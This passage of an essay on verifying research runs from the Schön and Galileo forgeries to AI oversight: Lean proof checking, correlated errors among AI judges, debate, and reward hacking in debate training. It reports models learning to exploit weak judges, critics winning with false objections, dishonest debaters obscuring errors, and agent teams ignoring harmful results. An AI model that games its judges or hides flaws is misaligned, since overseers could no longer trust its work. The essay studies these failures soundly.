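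Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author, asked for more data and experimental details, but later said this had not been enough. Asking for more data is a weak check on someone who can fabricate it. A visit to Konstanz would have been a stronger check, because Schön would have had to show Batlogg a working device. Several physicists could not understand why he never went. The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. It asked whether Batlogg should have insisted on exceptional proof for such extraordinary results, but found no accepted standard to judge him by.

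Managers at Bell Labs had heard of problems with Schön's work in autumn 2001, and put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

The referees had less evidence than the co-authors. Each judged a single manuscript, while most of the matching curves were in different papers. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told *Physics Today* that referees have to assume good faith, and that screening every paper for fraud would do great damage to science. This is a fair objection to inspecting laboratories but a weak one to comparing an author's new graphs with the old ones, which takes little effort and which software can largely do.

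Goodstein had taught for years that scientists who fake data tend to be under career pressure, think they already know the right answer, and work in fields where experiments are hard to repeat exactly. He thought Schön fitted all three criteria. Only the third helps a checker much, since most scientists feel career pressure and believe their own theories. It suggests that witnesses and raw data matter most in fields where experiments are hard to repeat, because a failed repetition proves less there.

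### The paper MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool that suggested recipes for new materials. It described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science, lists the main results. With the tool, the scientists supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more prototypes, with the best scientists gaining the most.

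Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, called the study "fantastic", and his colleague David Autor said he was "floored" by it. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that *Nature* highlighted the study and that it came up in testimony to Congress. Because the company was anonymous, readers could not ask it for the data or even check with it that the experiment had taken place.

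The inquiry began on 5 January 2025, when Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Acemoglu and Autor. He thought the technology was too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a valuable tool secret. Acemoglu and Autor looked into it and took the case to MIT's discipline committee in February. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data and had asked arXiv, the online archive that hosted the paper, to mark the paper as withdrawn.

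MIT has kept its findings private, so the public evidence comes from other sources. Both 3M and Corning told Dugan and Lahart that they had run no such experiment and had given Toner-Rodgers no data. He had also apparently registered the web address corningresearch.com, which he could have used to send emails that seemed to come from Corning. He told other students that the data were real, and that he had faked only a data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. The two denials make this hard to believe but do not quite rule it out, since The BS Detector thought that Dow or DuPont might also roughly fit the description.

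There were warning signs in the paper and its drafts:

- A draft from April 2024 had the scientists working in 421 teams. By September there were 221.
- The share of ideas that came from the AI tool fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57% between the same drafts.
- Nearly every result was clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a study of a real workplace.
- The paper used one measure of novelty for metals, polymers and everything else, which made little sense to a materials scientist. The resulting graph closely resembled one from a study of drugs that the paper cited.

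The BS Detector published these criticisms of the results after MIT's announcement, when the faults were easier to see. The first readers were mostly economists, and few of them could have judged the materials science. Comparing the drafts, however, needed no special expertise. A checker can look for changes between them, as they would in a dealer's accounts of where a painting came from.

### Four checks in order of strength

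Both cases suggest the same sequence of checks, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can expose | Schön | The MIT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the raw data | Missing files, copied values, numbers no instrument would give | Almost no raw data existed | A request to confirm the files with the company would probably have failed |
| Rerun the analysis | Miscalculations, undisclosed choices | Replotting the numbers in a draft revealed the factor of 3.96 | Probably nothing, if he invented the data with care |
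| Repeat the experiment in front of a witness | Results the maker cannot produce | Probably no working device | A visit to the company would have settled whether the experiment existed |
| Have someone else repeat it | Errors and tricks particular to one laboratory | Many failures, which were hard to interpret | A trial at another company, which might honestly differ |

A correct program run on invented data will reproduce the invented result exactly. This can be falsely reassuring, because rerunning an analysis is easy to mistake for repeating an experiment.

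Missing raw data are only weak evidence of fraud, because honest scientists lose files too. But Schön had no raw data, notebooks, surviving devices or witnesses, and an honest scientist would rarely lack all four. A journal or employer could ask for these before publication, when an honest author can still provide them.

The strongest check is usually the slowest, so it makes sense to start with the quicker ones. Ranking the checks by strength assumes that outside repetition gives a clear result. For the single-layer transistor, physicists might have learned more from an hour of repeating the experiment in front of a witness in Konstanz than from six months of trying to repeat it at Delft.

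### Rerunning AI-written research

These checks are easier to apply to much AI-generated research, because it consists of running programs on data. An AI system can provide its code, data and settings, and a checker then needs only computer time to rerun everything, whereas nobody could copy Schön's machine. Rerunning the work would expose an agent that invented its results without running anything.

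Rerunning a paper's original code would not expose a mistake in that code. If a program accidentally trains a model on the questions used to test it, every rerun will give the same inflated score. A better check is for someone else to write a new program from the paper's description alone. Differences between the two results point to an error in one program or a gap in the description.

To find out how often AI-written research reproduces, someone would have to choose papers at random and redo the work in each one. If 70 out of 100 reproduced, the true rate would probably be between 60% and 79%.

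Retraction counts are easier to collect, but they don't measure whether results can be reproduced. Sokolov's *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* reports that 23.6% of all retractions in 2025 carried a tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. To judge quality from that figure, we would need to know how many papers AI helped to write. If the same tag would fit 20% of all papers, those papers were only about 1.2 times as likely as others to be retracted. If it would fit 2%, they were about 15 times as likely. A paper with AI-written text may also report real measurements, and a paper that nobody can reproduce may never be retracted.

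### Is checking easier than making?

Many plans for using AI in research assume that people can check work they could not have done themselves. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that this assumption is less reliable than it looks, while Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended a version of it.

People often point to problems such as passwords, where testing a guess is much easier than finding the right one. Computer scientists put these problems in a class called NP, which roughly means that their solutions are easy to check. Wentworth objects that this proves little, because the class leaves out every problem where checking is hard. As a counterexample, he says that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

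Christiano replies that a checker need not accept every program. If a program doesn't obviously stop, the checker can ask for a clearer one. He also argues from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it.

Wentworth argues that reviewing seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing one carried the death penalty, he says, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

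Wentworth also makes a counting argument. Of all the ten-page research proposals that would look good to a given reader, only some are good. If one in a hundred is, a maker who aims only for proposals that look good will produce a bad one 99 times out of 100. Christiano objects that the argument would apply equally to human authors and that it ignores the reader's skill. He accepts that fooling someone is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he thinks good work soon becomes easier when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics are looking for holes.

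The critics matter to Christiano's position because a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. Discovering a security hole in a program may take months, but once someone has described it, others can usually test it quickly. He therefore expects AI systems to help by pointing out flaws in other systems' work.

Schön's case supports him on this point. Once someone had pointed to the two graphs, anyone could confirm the match in minutes. Elkan also needed far less effort to question the MIT paper than a real trial with 1,018 scientists would have taken. Sending work back would have suited both cases. Bell Labs could have held a paper until a colleague had seen the device working, and MIT could have asked the company for confirmation. These checks would also have delayed some honest work on fragile devices or confidential data.

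But both cases also show why Wentworth worries. Co-authors and referees read Schön's papers for years without noticing the repeated noise. If he had added fresh random noise to each curve, comparing the curves would have found nothing. The effort of checking a result should be weighed against the effort of faking it, and faking a curve takes very little, while the honest experiment was so hard that nobody could do it.

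Two exposed frauds are also a biased sample for settling the argument, because they leave out frauds that nobody detected. Wentworth similarly argues that we lack known examples of cases where checking is extremely hard because people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano thinks researchers can still look for such cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as in software, where someone can demonstrate a security hole by exploiting it.

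Even with good critics, a list of confirmed flaws does not show that no others remain. Deciding whether a result is right therefore takes more than checking each objection. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide part of what else is needed.

### What a proof checker establishes

To use a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. A small core program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from earlier steps, the definitions and a few basic assumptions called axioms. If any step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

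Checking a proof in Lean removes most of what helped Schön. A proof cannot pass by looking smooth or by coming from a famous laboratory, and anyone with the file can repeat the check. The remaining risk on the machine side is a fault in the kernel. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through, and an AI system that optimises for acceptance might find another. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that people need to run some tests before relying on code written by an AI system.

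The kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version has to state that there are primes p and q with n = p + q. If the author types n ≤ p + q instead, the theorem becomes easy to prove, because there are infinitely many primes and two large enough ones always satisfy this inequality. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reader might think that it proved Goldbach's conjecture.

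People therefore still have to check several things:

- whether the statement, including every definition it uses, means what the author claims;
- whether its conditions can all be true together, since anything follows from a contradiction;
- whether the proof relies on extra axioms or unfinished steps;
- whether the result is new and gives credit to earlier work.

How hard it is to check a formal proof depends on the statement and hardly at all on the proof's length. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It has 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of volunteers ran the proof through Lean on their own computers, and that the Lean community certified it within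 a day. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, using definitions already in its shared library.

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists was harder to assess because its statement is complicated. Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and physicists had used it for decades without a rigorous construction. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on, a problem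 no proof checker would have detected.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that broke its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it.

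About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A complete Lean proof would have caught the error, because the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. The three withdrawals are a little under 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code. That figure counts only the fatal errors somebody found, so it is a poor estimate of the true error rate until mathematicians have read the others with equal care.

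Lean code attached to a paper does not always prove the paper's main result. Xena, quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4, a more limited result. Xena still considers that an impressive achievement and points out that OpenAI never claimed the code proved more. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formal proofs.

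A mathematician can often find such a mismatch by comparing two statements, without reading either proof. Doing this for 290 theorems is still a lot of work, and by mid-November nobody had systematically done the recommended tests for the whole release. By then, OpenAI had changed how it published new results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, the company described its manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

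The Yang–Mills reviewers were one such group, and they held back OpenAI's material while they checked it. Douglas and colleagues came to think that a short, fixed delay is valuable because it lets a result appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. They also thought that the reviewers should not set the length of the delay. On 25 November they released everything they were still holding, marking each item as unassessed.

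## Choosing examiners who will not all make the same mistake

Outside reviewers, like the group that checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, are useful because they may notice something the authors missed. They are much less useful if they share the authors' blind spots, or if each assumes that the others have already settled the main question. A large team of specialists accepted a forged copy of a book by Galileo as genuine mainly because each relied on the others' conclusions.

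### The New York Galileo

Galileo's *Sidereus Nuncius* ("Starry Messenger"), published in Venice in 1610, described mountains on the Moon and four moons circling Jupiter. Most surviving copies contain etchings of the Moon, but about a dozen have blank spaces where the etchings would be. In 2005 the New York bookseller Martayan Lan bought a copy with ink drawings in those spaces. It also had a Galileo signature on the title page and the library stamp of his friend Prince Federico Cesi. The historian Massimo Mazzotti, writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books, says the firm paid half a million dollars and thought the book might sell for ten million if the drawings were Galileo's.

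The German art historian Horst Bredekamp concluded that they were, and in 2008 an international team he had assembled began examining the book in Berlin. Paul Needham, a Princeton librarian and expert on early printing, argued that the copy was a set of proofs, trial sheets printed before the main run. The team published two volumes on the book in 2011. It accepted no money from the owner.

The book was a modern forgery. The team described its mistakes in a third volume, *A Galileo Forgery*, edited by Bredekamp (2014). The examiners had noticed many oddities, but the theory that the book was a proof copy seemed to explain them.

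| What the examiners noticed | How they explained it | Where it really came from |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks slightly unlike those in other copies | The printer used up leftover paper for proofs | Someone had made modern paper with imitation watermarks |
| Poorer paper than in other copies | Proofs did not need good paper | The paper was made of modern cotton fibre |
| More uncorrected misprints than in any other copy | Proofs come before corrections | The forger had probably copied pages with early misprints |
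| A letter L, damaged in other copies, that looked intact | Heavy ink had covered the damage | Someone had retouched the image before making printing plates |

A proof copy could differ from the finished book in almost any way, so anyone who believed they were examining a proof copy would learn little from such differences.

The specialists also relied on one another's conclusions in a circular way. When Needham first saw the book, in February 2008, he knew that Bredekamp had argued that the drawings were authentic. He noticed the odd watermarks the same day and thought that the sheets might be proofs. He now writes that the different paper was also a strong hint of forgery, a possibility he suspects he never took seriously. The paper specialists took no fibre samples because nobody disputed that the paper was old, and they believed the printing was genuine. According to Mazzotti, Bredekamp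 had received assurances about the paper and binding. Needham's proof theory then seemed to support Bredekamp's view of the drawings independently, although Needham knew that view when he formed the theory.

*Stern*'s secrecy had kept most of the Hitler Diaries from outside examiners, but this team had the whole book and several years to study it.

One astronomer, Owen Gingerich of Harvard, objected in 2009 that one of the drawings showed the Moon on its side. That made little sense in the book, but it matched a sheet of Galileo's sketches in Florence, where he had turned one picture sideways to save space. Gingerich thought a forger had copied the sketch without understanding it. William Shea, a historian of science at Padua, replied that anyone skilled enough to forge the drawings would hardly have made such a mistake. This is a poor argument, because it would turn every forger's mistake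 into evidence that the item is genuine.

### Three weeks in May 2012

Nick Wilding, a historian at Georgia State University, received the two volumes to review. He compared the Cesi stamp in the New York copy with genuine ones, which all have a gap in one of the lines around the emblem. The New York stamp had no gap. The team's essay on the stamp had included a photograph of it, but no comparison with other examples.

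On 9 May 2012 Wilding wrote to Needham about Marino Massimo De Caro, the man who had sold the book. De Caro was under investigation for stealing from the library he directed in Naples, and he also seemed to be the source of two forged copies of another book by Galileo. On the morning of 14 May, Needham replied that the New York book was "absolutely not a forged copy", but by early afternoon he was worried.

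Wilding had sent Needham a picture of the title page of another *Sidereus Nuncius* that came from De Caro. Both title pages had a stray mark beside a letter P and the misprint "pepiodis" for "periodis", which appeared in no other known copy. Needham traced the mark to a facsimile published in 1964. The copy photographed for it had a small flaw in the paper at that point, which the facsimile reproduced as a black mark, so a book printed in 1610 could not have had the mark.

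Needham examined the New York copy again on 18 May, with detailed photographs of a genuine one, and found no evidence that it had been printed from modern plates. On 31 May he put it beside Columbia University's copy and was certain within about twenty minutes that it was a forgery. The best evidence was a damaged piece of type, a letter L, that the printer had used on three pages, one after another. The damage shows on all three pages in genuine copies, but the letter is intact on all three in the New York copy. If those pages were proofs, the damaged type would have had to become intact again twice during printing.

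When the team met again in October, it compared the book with genuine copies and known forgeries. The paper still looked convincing enough that outside specialists disagreed about it. Fibre samples then showed that it was made of cotton linters, short fibres that nobody could separate from the seed until the nineteenth century. X-ray and infrared tests again found nothing modern. De Caro later told *The New Yorker* that he had made the book with helpers, though the team found his account incomplete and partly inconsistent with the physical evidence.

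Bredekamp blamed the failure largely on the forger's extraordinary skill. Needham disagreed, because the book was full of fatal flaws and it took only three weeks to prove the forgery once somebody raised a serious doubt. Needham's explanation fits the evidence better. Wilding had to rely on Needham to inspect the book, but Wilding had looked at different evidence, mainly the stamp and the seller's other books, and had not helped develop the theory that the book was a proof copy.

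### What a third opinion is worth

Suppose three examiners each miss 10% of forgeries. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same forgery only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 5% of forgeries exploit a weakness that all three share, all three miss about 5%, which is fifty times as many. Each examiner still misses 10% when tested alone, so individual tests would not reveal the shared weakness.

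The table compares several panels. An item passes only if every examiner accepts it, and the last column assumes that all genuine items pass.

| Panel | Forgeries that everyone accepts | Highest possible likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 10% | 10 |
| Three with independent errors | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Three who share the weakness | 5.0% | 20 |
| Ten who share the weakness | 5.0% | 20 |
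| Two who share it and one who does not | 0.5% | 190 |
| Two who share it and one who does not, but who misses 30% of forgeries | 1.6% | 63 |

Adding seven more examiners with the same weakness to a panel of three barely reduces the number of forgeries that every examiner misses. Replacing one of the original three with a much worse examiner, whose errors are independent of the others', cuts that number by more than two-thirds.

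This works only if one objection is enough to hold an item back. In a majority vote, the two examiners with the shared weakness would outvote the third, just as Gingerich would have lost a vote in 2009. But if the panel rejected every item that drew an objection, it would turn away more genuine items too. A reasonable compromise is to run another test, such as taking a fibre sample, whenever an examiner objects.

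### AI judges that fail together

Developers often combine the votes of several AI judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

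A standard formula converts such results into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time.

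Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible answers. But human annotators had an effective number of 5.8 on the same questions, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Newer, more accurate models still make the same mistakes as one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula, the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that more accurate models share more of their errors.

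Wrong answer keys could account for some of these shared errors, because a faulty key marks several accurate models wrong on the same question. This matters most for judges that are seldom wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports strongly correlated errors in numerical estimates by 15 small models. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference to the correlation.

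Hossain and colleagues also found that strong and weak models shared few errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies scored 93.3% on their own. The small models added independent information, but also many errors, and a simple vote could not separate the two. They might be more useful for deciding which cases a person should look at.

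The same pattern appears in other kinds of work:

- On questions about Colombian law, models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

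Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from a small model instead of one raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Agreement between AI judges can also hide a bias that people do not share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour. AI judges' ratings tended to match the self-descriptions, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Adding more AI judges would make the result look more reliable without correcting the bias.

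### Preferring one's own work

An AI judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own medical answers higher than other models ranked the same answers. Hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the answers themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), all nine judges tested gave higher scores to models whose answers were more like their own.

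A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how researchers try to separate quality from bias, for example by using questions with known answers. In *UDA* (2025), some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. Anyone who uses an AI judge therefore needs to measure that judge's bias, and choosing one from a different company is only a partial safeguard.

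### What AI judges let through

AI judges tend to err by accepting bad work. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small models made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers and the rest by rejecting correct ones.

Flaws in reasoning are harder to find than wrong answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined science solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut, skipping the reasoning the problem was meant to test. AI judges missed these shortcuts mostly on problems they could not have solved themselves. The judges' standards also differed. On the same 300 solutions, models from Google and Anthropic flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%, partly because it responded to stricter instructions by flagging more.

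These results come from judging answers to set problems. A reviewer of a whole scientific paper also has to judge whether the data are real and what the authors left out, which Schön's referees failed to do. A judge's score on set problems is weak evidence of whether it can do this. But a judge that misses flaws beyond its own ability will be least reliable on the research where people most need help.

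### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. They hoped the opponent of a false claim would have the ability and incentive to find a flaw in it, so the judge would only have to confirm the flaw.

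Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software:

1. One AI system writes a large change to a program.
2. Its opponent claims that a particular function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
3. The author traces the function step by step to defend it.
4. The opponent challenges one step, which relies on a shared software library.
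5. The author cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation is for a different version.

The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

By 2024, experiments on debate had produced mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters lacked this advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

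Carro and colleagues then tested debate on people's existing beliefs about unfamiliar science and technology. They chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy, but only from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

AI judges benefited less consistently. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the judges were different models. In Berlin, too, a group that already shared a theory easily set aside Gingerich's objection.

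Debate also depends on a judge who is not swayed by presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Slanted rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the rhetoric had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect is probably smaller, though a system trained to win debates would also favour rhetoric that works.

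### Training by debate

The newest experiments use debate to train models. As with RLHF, a model rewarded for convincing a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique, and the critic received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

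Without a critic, the judge grew steadily worse at telling right from wrong solutions, while the model's reward kept rising. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly. For a developer who cannot check answers, the small gain in accuracy matters less than knowing that longer training will not make the model worse unnoticed.

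The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without the limit, critics wrote more and more and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think the players will probably fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by other researchers, critics learned to win with false objections.

In this experiment, one model played both author and critic, just as one model played both debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. If the model cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, neither side will raise it, and the judge will hear them debate only other points.

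### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into many smaller ones, so that both sides know there is an error somewhere but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020, after it had arisen naturally in experiments with human debaters. It puts the honest debater at a disadvantage, because finding one bad step among thousands is harder than making an argument long and complicated.

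One reply is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check, but this loses most of the time debate was meant to save. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have the opponent estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The debater making the argument must then show that one of those estimates is wrong. If neither side can find the error, the opponent wins, so a tangled argument no longer benefits the side that made it.

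An early version of their main proof contained an error. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected it, and with Brown-Cohen they then developed a simpler method. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate it with an AI system, Alice, who says that most of the published papers on a question support her claim. Suppose there are 99 papers:

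- If Alice says that 66 support her and the claim is false, at most 49 really do. At least 17 of her 66 are therefore wrong, or about one in four. Her opponent, Bob, can check ten at random and has about a 96% chance of finding a false one.
- If Alice says that 50 support her, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority. Checking ten gives Bob only a 20% chance of finding it.

The new rule lets Bob win the debate by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile, so she has to find one that would survive a few mistakes, and random checks will catch her if it is false. The same method works when each smaller claim rests on others. If each claim rests on 99 others, there are 970,299 claims three levels down. But if every level is as robust as the 66-paper case, each run of the debate has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim, and Bob can repeat the debate until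 he is confident.

The drawback is that some true claims lose because nobody can find a robust argument for them. Mathematical proofs are an obvious problem, since one wrong step in a thousand can ruin a proof, but a proof checker can check those that are written formally. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers. Their guarantees assume that the judge decides the last small question correctly, and Liu and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

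### When nobody owns the whole problem

AI teams can also miss faults because each member checks only its own part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $108,000 at $4,000 each, which is over the $100,000 budget.

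The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models and 5 points or less for two less capable ones. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so results on one task are a poor guide to results on another.

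The team and the single agent used the same model, so a different blind spot cannot explain the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of it to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they saw a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. An AI model counted these behaviours from the transcripts, so the counts could contain errors.

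Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any part of it.

The Galileo team had a similar gap. It had specialists for the paper, printing and drawings, but nobody whose main job was to argue that the whole book was a forgery. Someone in that role, with authority to order a fibre test, might have exposed the forgery in 2008.

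### What outside examiners are allowed to see

The most thorough outside examination of an AI company in 2026 relied on extensive access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had staff at the company for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

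Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose such removals, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Disclosing the removals is much better than leaving evidence out silently, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another examiner might have reached a different conclusion from it.

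Access did affect what METR could say. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen only some of the private evidence behind the report, as its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains, so it was mostly limited to judging the argument.

METR could read the private version of Anthropic's August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own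 early warning threshold.

An examiner who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be lenient, even if the company isn't paying. METR's published disagreement is some evidence that METR was not lenient. A second outside group could check METR's interpretation, but if it used the same interviews and internal data, it would inherit any gaps or errors in them. The second group would add more by collecting some of its own evidence, for example by running its own tests on the models or choosing which employees to interview.

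## Questioning and watching the maker

A checker can also ask the maker how an item was made, or watch the maker at work. Both methods have exposed forgeries that specialists had examined and accepted as genuine. The document dealer Mark Hofmann explained his forgeries after police arrested him for murder, and a newspaper filmed the archaeologist Shinichi Fujimura burying stone tools that he planned to present as discoveries. A checker can question and watch an AI model far more closely than was possible with either man, but recent tests show that a model's account of its own work is often unreliable.

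### Mark Hofmann's documents

Hofmann sold historical documents in Salt Lake City. In the early 1980s he forged many of them, mostly papers about the founding of the Mormon church. His career began in 1980 with a sheet of strange characters that he said he had found folded inside a seventeenth-century Bible. A follower of the church's founder, Joseph Smith, was known to have shown such a sheet to the classical scholar Charles Anthon.

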